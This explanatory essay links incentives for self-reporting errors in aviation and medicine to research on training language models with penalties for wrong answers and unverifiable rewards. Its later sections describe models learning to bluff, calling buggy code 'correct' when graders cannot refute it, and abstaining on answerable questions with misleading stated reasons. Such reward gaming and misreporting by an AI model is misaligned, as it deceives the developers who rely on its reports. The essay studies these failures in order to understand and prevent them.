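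KPMG's *Changes to Canada's anti-greenwashing laws* (2026) warns that the amendments may increase uncertainty for businesses instead of reducing it. But the amendments do separate two parts of the original law, because they relax the standard of evidence while keeping the duty to have evidence. If companies now restore their old claims with evidence, the stricter standard was probably deterring them from making claims they could support.

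## Systems that ask people to report their own errors

Fact-checkers, tax inspectors and regulators check claims that people and companies have made. But a pilot who strays onto the wrong runway in fog, or a nurse who gives a wrong dose to a patient who recovers anyway, may not have to say anything. A penalty for false claims doesn't apply if they stay silent, because there is no claim to check. Aviation and medicine have tried to get people to report such errors, mostly by promising to punish them less if they do.

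### The price of coming forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less the punishment has to be. An offender will come forward if the charge for doing so is no more than the expected penalty for staying quiet:

charge for self-reporting ≤ detection rate × penalty

Suppose a factory that spills waste pays a penalty of 10 if an inspector finds out, and inspectors visit half of all factories. Staying quiet costs 5 on average, so the factory will report the spill if the charge for reporting it is 5 or less. If that charge is exactly 5, a spill costs the same on average as it would without self-reporting, so no factory has a new reason to spill.

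Self-reporting saves inspectors time. Suppose 20 of 100 factories spill waste, and inspectors visit half of the factories that don't report a spill. They make 50 visits if no factory confesses, and 40 if all 20 do. Factories that dislike risk also benefit, because confessing replaces an uncertain penalty with a fixed charge.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they overlook one spill in five, the highest charge that still brings confessions falls from 5 to 4. If they also blame one in ten of the clean factories they visit, a clean factory expects to lose 0.5, so it would do better to confess to a spill that never happened if the charge were below 0.5. Kaplow and Shavell point out that once all the guilty confess, everyone inspectors punish for a false denial is innocent.

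An offender might also admit to something small to hide something large. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to check people less the more they admit. Suppose a factory pays 5 for reporting a large spill and 2 for reporting a small one, and pays 10 in total if it is caught misreporting. Inspectors should then visit half of the factories that report nothing, 37.5% of those that report a small spill and none of those that report a large one. A factory that reports a large spill as a small one pays 2 at once and has a 37.5% chance of paying another 8, so on average it pays 5, the same as if it had reported the large spill.

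In this model, offenders who confess still keep what they gained from the offence. An agent that admits to a failed test loses the reward for apparent success, so it would need a smaller penalty than those offenders, or even a reward, to confess.

The charge for confessing also has to be tiny where detection is rare. If inspectors found only one spill in 50, factories would pay no more than 0.2 to confess. Many aviation errors are similarly hard to detect. For example, two planes that pass too close and land safely leave investigators little evidence.

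### Pilots and air traffic controllers

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has taken reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so it had NASA run the system. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes names from the reports and has never breached confidentiality. It also returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt.

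The receipt is useful if the FAA hears about the mistake from someone else. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
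- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

A pilot therefore gives up almost nothing by reporting, and is protected from a penalty if the violation is discovered. But a finding against the pilot could rule out a waiver for another violation in the next five years. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA asks people not to send them, and passes on any it receives without removing the reporter's name.

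The effect of such protection is easier to see in Denmark, which changed its rules abruptly. Danish pilots already filed reports, but the authorities could prosecute them over the contents. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose what the reports contained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. Air traffic controllers who feared sanctions were not reporting planes that had come too close together.

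A Danish law on flight safety reporting took effect in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the law protects people who report an incident within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline over it, and makes it an offence to reveal their identity. Failing to report is also an offence, punishable by a fine.

In the new system's first year, controllers' reports rose from 15 to 980, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. This exaggerates the change, because the system also collected many kinds of event that controllers had not reported before. Reports of planes coming too close, which they had already been making, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

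Immunity alone doesn't explain this. The law simultaneously lowered the penalty for people who reported, raised the penalty for silence and guaranteed confidentiality. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the first two changes both encourage reporting, so their effects can't be separated using the Danish figures. The 1998 drop followed the release of reports, which suggests that confidentiality mattered too.

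In the Netherlands, by contrast, reporting fell. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned its take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility after its pilots saw a Boeing 747 on the runway. The control tower had given the wrong instructions. Prosecutors won convictions against controllers, but the court imposed no punishment, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024). Controllers' incident reports fell by 50% over the years of the case, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blamed prosecutions of this kind for a "don't get caught" culture, Moxon reported in the magazine *Flight International*.

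The controllers could not have known that the court would impose no punishment, and a trial lasting years is itself a penalty. Reporting rose in the country where the law removed the threat of prosecution and fell in the one where prosecutors carried it out, but neither country had a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

### More errors or more candour

In the 1990s the researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two American teaching hospitals, where trained investigators spent six months looking for errors by reading charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, gives rates from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had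 more recorded errors (correlation 0.74).

Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to talk about their errors. Good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators learned of only because someone reported them, but a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that also showed up in the charts. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

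With only eight units, chance could account for the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. Edmondson wrote that she could not separate, in her data, the errors people made from the errors that came to light. Any count of reports has the same problem, because the count is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people report. If a hospital has 100 errors and its staff report 15% of them, it records 15. If errors fall to 60 the next year and staff report half, it records 30, so recorded errors double even though actual errors fell by 40%.

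Regulators in England have used hospitals' incident-reporting rates to help judge their safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) advised against this. The study found no significant link between a hospital trust's reporting rate and its death rate, after allowing for how ill its patients were. Reporting rates were also not significantly higher at trusts where more staff had recently seen an incident (a correlation of 0.09), but they were significantly higher at trusts where staff said reporting was encouraged (0.26).

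Danish figures on private planes that entered runways by mistake are similarly hard to interpret. There were 23 reports in 2002 and 52 in 2003, after the authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. The campaign is unlikely to have made pilots more careless, so it probably made people more likely to report. The count then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Christensen presents this as a gradual improvement, and it may well be one, but the count would also have fallen if pilots had lost interest in reporting.

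Telling the two apart requires looking for errors without relying on people to admit them. If an audit of randomly chosen charts finds 20 errors and staff had reported 5 of them, staff are reporting about a quarter of their errors. *Getting the whole story* (2021) proposes patients' complaints as another check on what staff report. A developer can similarly audit the logs from a sample of an agent's sessions and count how many of the failures the agent mentioned.

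### Fear of punishment in hospitals

Several studies have tested whether health workers who fear punishment report fewer errors. Eshetie, Aytenew and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and its associated factors of medical error reporting among healthcare professionals*, combined 24 Ethiopian studies covering 6,745 staff. Those who feared administrative sanctions had 60% lower odds of reporting errors, but that estimate comes from only four of the studies, and its margin of error runs from 24% to 96% lower. Sixteen of the 24 studies concerned harmful reactions to drugs, which can happen without any mistake.

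Howell and colleagues found a weak link in the same direction in England. Trusts that staff described as punishing people involved in incidents had lower reporting rates, with a correlation of −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between trusts.

Leniency alone evidently isn't enough to get staff to report errors. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* (2019) compared one department's survey answers with results from Sweden, Germany and the United States. The Swiss staff gave their department a good score for not punishing errors, yet their reporting was among the lowest. American staff gave their hospitals the worst score on punishment and reported the most. The researchers lacked the raw data to test these differences, and countries differ in many other ways, such as how easy it is to file a report.

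Changing how managers treat mistakes would be a better test than comparing hospitals. In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital to respond to errors without automatic blame, then surveyed 400 of the hospital's nurses. The nurses said they kept silent less and reported errors more than before the training. The study had no control group, and nurses whose managers had just taken the course may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

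Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported by staff. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (2026), a systematic review, found no study that followed staff over time and measured how their actual reporting changed with how their organization responded to incidents. Fear of punishment probably suppresses reports in hospitals, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

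### Whether immunity makes people careless

The obvious objection to immunity is that people will take less care if they can confess without penalty, and Kaplow and Shavell's model supports it. Suppose a mechanic saves effort worth 0.3 points by skipping an inspection, which creates a one-in-ten chance of an error. If an unreported error brings an average penalty of 5 points, skipping the inspection brings an expected penalty of 0.5 points, more than the effort saved. Under full immunity, the mechanic can report any error without penalty, so he skips the inspection. A penalty of between 3 and 5 points for reported errors would get him both to do the inspection and to report any error that happened anyway.

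But immunity can remove only the deterrence that already exists. If the mechanic's employer would discover one error in 50, a penalty of 10 makes skipping the inspection worse by an average of 0.02, far too little to change the decision. Immunity then removes almost no deterrence and brings in reports that the employer would otherwise never see.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a penalty can make people more careful, and GAIN Working Group E quotes both sides. The American Law Institute argued in 1962 that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care and draw on their experience before they act. Robinson and Grall replied in 1983 that negligent people are by definition unaware of the risk, so the threat arguably cannot deter them. This objection applies better to a slip of the hand than to the mechanic, who chose to skip the inspection.

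Reporting schemes deal with the objection mainly by excluding the worst conduct. The American waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes, and the Danish law doesn't cover sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Danish employers can also retrain controllers who report an error, or take them off the job, for safety but not as punishment. In the Netherlands, the Schiphol case helped bring about a compromise in which a judge, advised by an industry panel, decides whether a prosecutor may go ahead.

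Both the American and Danish schemes also exclude accidents, which are the most important events to report. In aviation this probably discourages few reports, because investigators will find out about a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. When detection is nearly certain, people have little to gain from silence, even if confessing brings close to the full penalty.

A fatal error in a hospital can be easy to miss. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, promptly reported a drug error that killed a patient. Her hospital fired her eight days later, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in March 2022, as recounted in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. Nurses now have a reason to stay silent about a similar mistake if they think nobody else will notice it.

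Excluding deliberate acts also leaves the people who commit them with no reason to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell showed that even a serious offender will confess if the penalty for confessing is low enough compared with the risk of staying silent. Their result holds however steeply penalties rise with the offence, a question on which Becker and Stigler disagreed. Under a scheme that offers full immunity for accidental violations and nothing for deliberate ones, a pilot who descended below the permitted altitude to save time can stay quiet, or can file a report within ten days and describe the descent as a lapse of attention. The altitude in that report would be accurate, but the FAA would find it very hard to disprove the claim of inattention.

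## Training models with a penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

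OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which score answers simply as right or wrong. It also compares two of the company's models on a test of this kind. One answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The first model has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the second would score −4.

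Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. For example, a question could include an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some national exams, including India's JEE, already state a penalty in their instructions. Without one, the question doesn't specify how cautious the model should be. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

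### Logic puzzles at six penalties

The proposal concerns tests, but a developer can use the same scoring as a training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out who was which from what five to seven inhabitants said about one another. The researchers trained separate copies with the penalty λ at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, using the same 80,000 puzzles and almost identical settings. About two-thirds of the puzzles were easy, and the rest contained complicated chains of "if" and "if and only if".

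With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues report that wrong answers fell below 2% at λ = 1, 2 and 5, although their test figures for λ = 1 (77.5% right, 19.5% abstentions) leave 3% wrong. Models trained with these penalties abstained on 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they mostly abstained where they would have made mistakes. At λ = 1, right answers fell moderately, from about 84% to 77.5%, a smaller drop than the one in wrong answers.

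Training was less smooth at λ = 10. Around step 80 of 312, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it declined only about 10% of them, though it still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. When it answered, it was right more than 99% of the time. The model trained at λ = 20 ended up declining every puzzle.

The threshold λ/(1 + λ) does not explain why the λ = 20 model never answered. At λ = 20, answering has a positive expected score if the model is more than about 95% sure, and the λ = 10 model's answers were correct more often than that. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while the λ = 20 model scored zero. The same small model could therefore learn a better strategy, but training with the harsher penalty did not produce it.

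### How training can end in silence

Part of the explanation may be how often the untrained model failed to finish. The researchers cut off each attempt at 4,096 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and treated an unfinished attempt as a wrong answer with an extra penalty of half λ. The untrained model ran past this limit on 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones, or about 47% overall. At λ = 20, each unfinished attempt lost 30 points. Even if every finished attempt had been right, the average score would have been about −13.5, while a quick "I don't know" scored 0. At λ = 1, the same calculation gives about −0.2, so the model had much less to gain from saying "I don't know".

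The models later learned to reason more briefly, and answering easy puzzles became worthwhile. But a model can only be rewarded for answering if it sometimes answers. Training compared eight attempts at each puzzle and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the model answers 1% of the time, all eight attempts will be "I don't know" for about 92% of puzzles. Those attempts all score 0, so none is above average and the puzzle has no effect on the model.

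The λ = 10 model presumably kept answering often enough to recover. Mohamadi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they appear to have trained only one model at each penalty, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The λ = 20 model might also have recovered with more training.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on trivia, mixing questions it usually got right with enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 questions it knew well. In all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from about 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

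To find the cause, they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made it stop answering questions it could answer. This can happen because training that makes "I don't know" more likely on one question also makes it more likely on others.

Developers often add a KL penalty to training, which pulls a model back toward its original behaviour. Mohamadi and colleagues had switched it off for the puzzles, but Che and colleagues proved that leaving it on may not prevent a collapse. If p is the probability of answering, training multiplies the effects of both the reward and the KL penalty by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so the pull back toward answering is weak once the model has almost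 stopped answering. Meanwhile, the average score climbs from a negative number toward zero, so a developer who watches only the score will think that training is going well.

A collapse is not always permanent. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again at some point between steps 6,300 and 7,900, though few developers would wait that long. Che and colleagues designed their mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. Their experiments therefore show that collapse can happen, but not how often it would happen with ordinary training data.

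They found that the size of the penalty can also stop mattering. Some training methods subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divide by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight attempts are "I don't know" and one is an answer. After the division, a wrong answer counts for −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 20, and a right one counts for +2.65. A model that rarely answers is then trained as if λ were 1, and learns to answer even when it is only 51% likely to be right. Mohamadi and colleagues' method leaves out this division.

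### Mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested it on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
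| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

The first point of penalty helped most, removing nearly half of the wrong answers while losing less than one right answer per hundred problems. Raising λ from 5 to 10 prevented only 2.5 more wrong answers per hundred and lost 19 right ones, almost eight for each mistake avoided. A developer who considers a mistake ten times as bad as a right answer is good would still benefit from that increase, but one who considers it only five times as bad would do better with the λ = 5 model.

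To estimate how many correct answers were lost through abstention, Mohamadi and colleagues tested the model trained without a penalty on the problems that each penalized model usually declined. It solved 34% of those declined by the λ = 1 model and 75% of those declined by the λ = 10 model. Severe penalties thus suppressed many answers that would probably have been right, an effect that the human experiments on lying could not measure.

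The reasons models gave for abstaining did not always reflect what they could do. On one logic puzzle that the unpenalized model solved on every attempt, the λ = 10 model abstained 72% of the time. In a sample of its reasoning, it followed much the same path toward the solution as the unpenalized model, then stopped, citing the time spent and the complexity. Of 44 abstentions the researchers read, 59% included reasons of this kind, such as "This is taking too long".

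Abstaining on nearly every question can also be the right response to the reward. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions, the λ = 10 model abstained on 99.6% of them. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 91% confidence. The most reliable of the other medical models, trained at λ = 5, was right on 87% of the 7% of questions it answered. The λ = 10 model therefore had little to gain by answering. A developer can distinguish this case from a collapse by forcing the model to answer and checking how many answers are right, as Che and colleagues did.

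Stating the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, was a poor substitute for training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH, varying the penalty λ at random between 0 and 10 and stating its value in the prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The 11 released models they tested barely responded to stated penalties.

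### Other studies of three-way rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, equivalent to λ = 1. The paper trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, with no collapse.

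They also varied the reward for abstaining. Paying more for "I don't know" has the same effect on the best choice as raising the penalty, so each version has an equivalent λ:

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The pattern resembles the one on MATH. Raising the penalty from 0.33 to 1 removes 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about one right answer. Raising it from 1 to 3 removes 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones.

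*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had less success with the same reward when training models to answer questions from memory. Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but its right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, and it abstained on 83% of questions. When the researchers reduced the number of questions per training step to 64, abstention reached 100% and learning stopped, so even a penalty of 1 can cause a collapse.

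Gao and colleagues traced the problem to questions on which every attempt was either wrong or an abstention. Early in training, these questions made up most of the cases that affected how often the model abstained. On such a question, "I don't know" always scores above the group's average, however small the penalty. This finding helps reconcile the two studies, because documents make it more likely that at least one attempt is right. When Wei and colleagues trained models without documents, the share of right answers fell instead of rising, from 40.1% to 38.7% for Llama and from 30.6% to 24.9% for Qwen.

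As a remedy, Gao and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" only if none of the model's attempts at the question was right, and otherwise penalized it like a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, they also scored half of the questions simply as right or wrong. Llama then got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ordinary three-way reward. The new method adds 7.8 right answers and 5.2 wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. It may also encourage guessing, since an honest "I don't know" is penalized if even one of the model's other attempts is right by luck.

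Che and colleagues removed abstention from training. Their model had to answer every question and was scored on both its answer and a separate estimate of its confidence. The developer could then discard answers below a chosen confidence level. This kept the model from learning to abstain on every question, and in their experiments accuracy and calibration improved together. Mohamadi and colleagues had earlier tried a similar approach on MATH with less success, using a model that stated its confidence in words. With the cutoff for λ = 10, that model gave 42.7% right answers and 2.6% wrong ones, while a model trained directly at λ = 10 gave 62.9% and 2.8%. The cutoff required 91% confidence, and the first model had stated less than that for many of its right answers, so they were discarded.

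### Tasks with no room for vagueness

In all these experiments, the model could give an exact answer or say that it didn't know. A vague answer earned no credit. If the model solving a logic puzzle correctly named four of five inhabitants and left out the fifth, the grader treated the answer as badly formatted and deducted 1.5λ, more than it deducted for naming all five and getting one wrong. In the payoff model, this makes the reward for vagueness, v, lower than the reward for silence at every positive λ. The experiments therefore show that a penalty can lead a model to say it doesn't know, but they cannot show whether a penalty would lead it to give vague answers.

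Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" does not cover other ways to express uncertainty, such as hedging, leaving out details and asking questions. A model asked for a birthday could say "sometime in autumn" instead of guessing "September 30". Che and colleagues note that they did not test even refusals in a model's own words, because their model had to choose between two fixed opening tokens.

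Training with a penalty for wrong answers could plausibly also favour vague answers if the grader gives them some credit. A rise in vague answers would be harder to notice than a rise in "I don't know" answers, which a developer can easily count.

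## Training models when one answer cannot be checked

When a model reviews code, a grader can use tests to confirm its claim that a program is wrong but not its claim that a program is right, because an input nobody tried may still break the program. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models with rewards for both kinds of claim.

In the code task, the model sees a short Python function and a description of what it should do. It can answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The grader runs the function and a correct version on that input and awards r points if the results differ. The model can also answer "correct", which always earns b points.

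One function in the task should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but the buggy copy uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9, but the buggy copy returns 7. A model that answers "buggy" and gives this input earns r, while a model that wrongly answers "correct" still earns b.

Half of the functions were correct. Hidden tests could have exposed all the buggy ones, but Bottman and Oblomkov left those tests out of the reward so that each buggy function represented one that a real test suite would miss. They call it a bluff when the model answers "correct" on a buggy function, and an attempt when it answers "buggy" with a counterexample. They define honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy, so a bug missed in good faith counts against the model as much as a bluff.

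The payoff model puts the answer "correct" in the same category as "the main problems are resolved" because the grader can't refute either, even though "correct" isn't vague.

### When bluffing pays more than trying

Suppose a model's counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy function, an attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. Training reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so in a group with both bluffs and attempts it will on average favour whichever pays more. The baseline prediction is that the model stays honest if:

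pr/b > 1

Before training with these rewards, 73.5% of the counterexamples from the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B worked. At that success rate, with b set at 0.3, r had to be above about 0.41 for attempting a counterexample to have a higher expected reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the rule on a second code model, Phi-3.5-mini, and on two other tasks. In the logic task, a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. It can support the answer "underivable" by listing everything that does follow, and a program can check the list. A program could also check a proof of "derivable", but the researchers gave 0.6 points for "derivable" without a valid proof so that it had the same role as "correct" in the code task. The proofs were two or three levels deep. The third task was school mathematics, in which "I don't know" was the safe answer.

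The table shows where honesty collapsed. A run counts as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more.

| Task and starting model | p | Nearest ratio where all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio where all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
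| Logic, three levels, after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The researchers measured p before training and fitted nothing to the results, so this was a real test of the rule. The test was loose, though, because several of the gaps are wide and most of their endpoints rest on a single run.

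In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar boundary by trying different rewards. They trained a small network to cross a maze for 1 point or walk to a nearby safe square for less. When the safe square was worth 0.3 points or more, the network soon went there every time. It could learn something useful when the safe square was worth less than the network's current success rate at crossing the maze. This is the same rule with r equal to 1, though Bottman and Oblomkov predicted their boundary from p instead of finding it by trial.

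### The race below the threshold

Two of the gaps in the table lie entirely below 1, so some models stayed honest when the rule predicted they would collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to changes in p during training. Bluffs become more common because they earn more reward, but the grader also reinforces successful attempts, so the remaining attempts get better. If pr rises above b while attempts are still common, honesty recovers, but if the attempts disappear first, the model has no successes left to learn from.

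To test this, they replaced the checker on the logic puzzles with a lottery. An answer of "underivable" then earned r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not its supporting list was right. The checker and the lottery gave the same average reward at the start, but under the lottery the model gained nothing by improving its lists.

At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, honesty in all four runs with the real checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. The success rate of attempts had risen from 77% to 86–87%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the checked runs, collapsed in two and ended in between in two, while it collapsed in all nine lottery runs.

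A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the attempts with the starting model's results on the same puzzles and found that choosing easier puzzles explained only about 1 point of a 12-point rise.

The race saves only runs that start close to the threshold. On the two-level puzzles, every run at 0.80 collapsed, and one of the two runs at 0.93 survived. The two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, so a developer watching those steps could not have told which would survive. The surviving run then fell faster than the other before it recovered.

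The researchers also built a simulation of the race. Before the runs on three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 had finished, they recorded its forecast that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0–0.2% for the lottery runs.

### Why honesty dips first

In runs just above the threshold, honesty falls at first, although the simple rule predicts that it should rise from the start in any run above the threshold. It falls because some functions really are correct, and on those "buggy" can never earn a reward, so training pushes the model toward answering "correct". The model doesn't keep its answers on the two kinds of function separate, so it also starts calling buggy functions "correct" more often.

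Bottman and Oblomkov derive a condition for honesty to rise at a given step of training:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c)/(Wₜ × b)

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward the functions on which the model still gives both answers. Wₒ and Wₜ measure how undecided the model is on the correct and the buggy functions, respectively. Each function adds h(1 − h) to its total, where h is the probability that the model answers "buggy". This is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. On correct functions, c is how much more reward the right answer gets than the wrong one, and it equals b in the code task. The effect of an update on one kind of function on the model's answers to the other is measured by s. When s is 0, the two kinds don't affect each other, and when s is 1, an update on either kind moves the answers on buggy functions by the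 same amount.

The researchers measured s from the models' gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. It was 0.89 for the Qwen model and 0.99 for Phi, so the models treated the two kinds of function almost alike. In terms of the plain success rate, pr/b had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. As training continues, the model's answers about the correct functions become settled, Wₒ shrinks, and the condition approaches the simple rule.

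At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's honesty fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. Phi's fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% after 200 steps. A developer who stopped either run at step 30 would probably have thought the collapse was permanent. Honesty fell much less on the two-level logic puzzles, from 99% to 84–94% at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then recovered to 94–98%.

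Training the Qwen model only on buggy functions removed the dip, as the condition predicts. The model called 92% of buggy functions buggy after 10 steps and all of them after 20. But with no correct functions in training, it was also calling every correct function buggy by step 30. The researchers ran this experiment only once.

### When honesty pays too much

The carry-over also works in the opposite direction. If attempts pay very well on buggy functions, the push toward "buggy" spreads to the correct ones and can overwhelm their own pull toward "correct". The measured values put this ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. The table shows the share of each kind of function that the models judged correctly at the end of training:

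| Ratio | Qwen, buggy functions | Qwen, correct functions | Phi, buggy functions | Phi, correct functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. A developer who tracked only how many bugs the models found would have thought this was the best setting.

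The Qwen model's average accuracy across the two kinds of function was 73% before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. The averages for Phi were 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%. Even the best ratio improved the models' verdicts by only about three points, which is not much more than sampling error, although their counterexamples worked more often. The reward mostly changed how readily the models answered "buggy" rather than how well they distinguished the two kinds of function.

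Larger models can also learn to find bugs that aren't there. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair buggy programs and rewarded them only when the repaired program passed its tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 correct programs. The share that a 4-billion-parameter model left untouched fell from 30.6% before training to 19.3% after it, and the share for a 27-billion-parameter model fell from 31.1% to 26.9%. These models never saw a correct program in training, so the result is closer to the run on buggy functions alone than to the ceiling. When the researchers added a reward for changing only the lines that needed it, the shares rose to 48.0% for the smaller model and 45.8% for the larger one.

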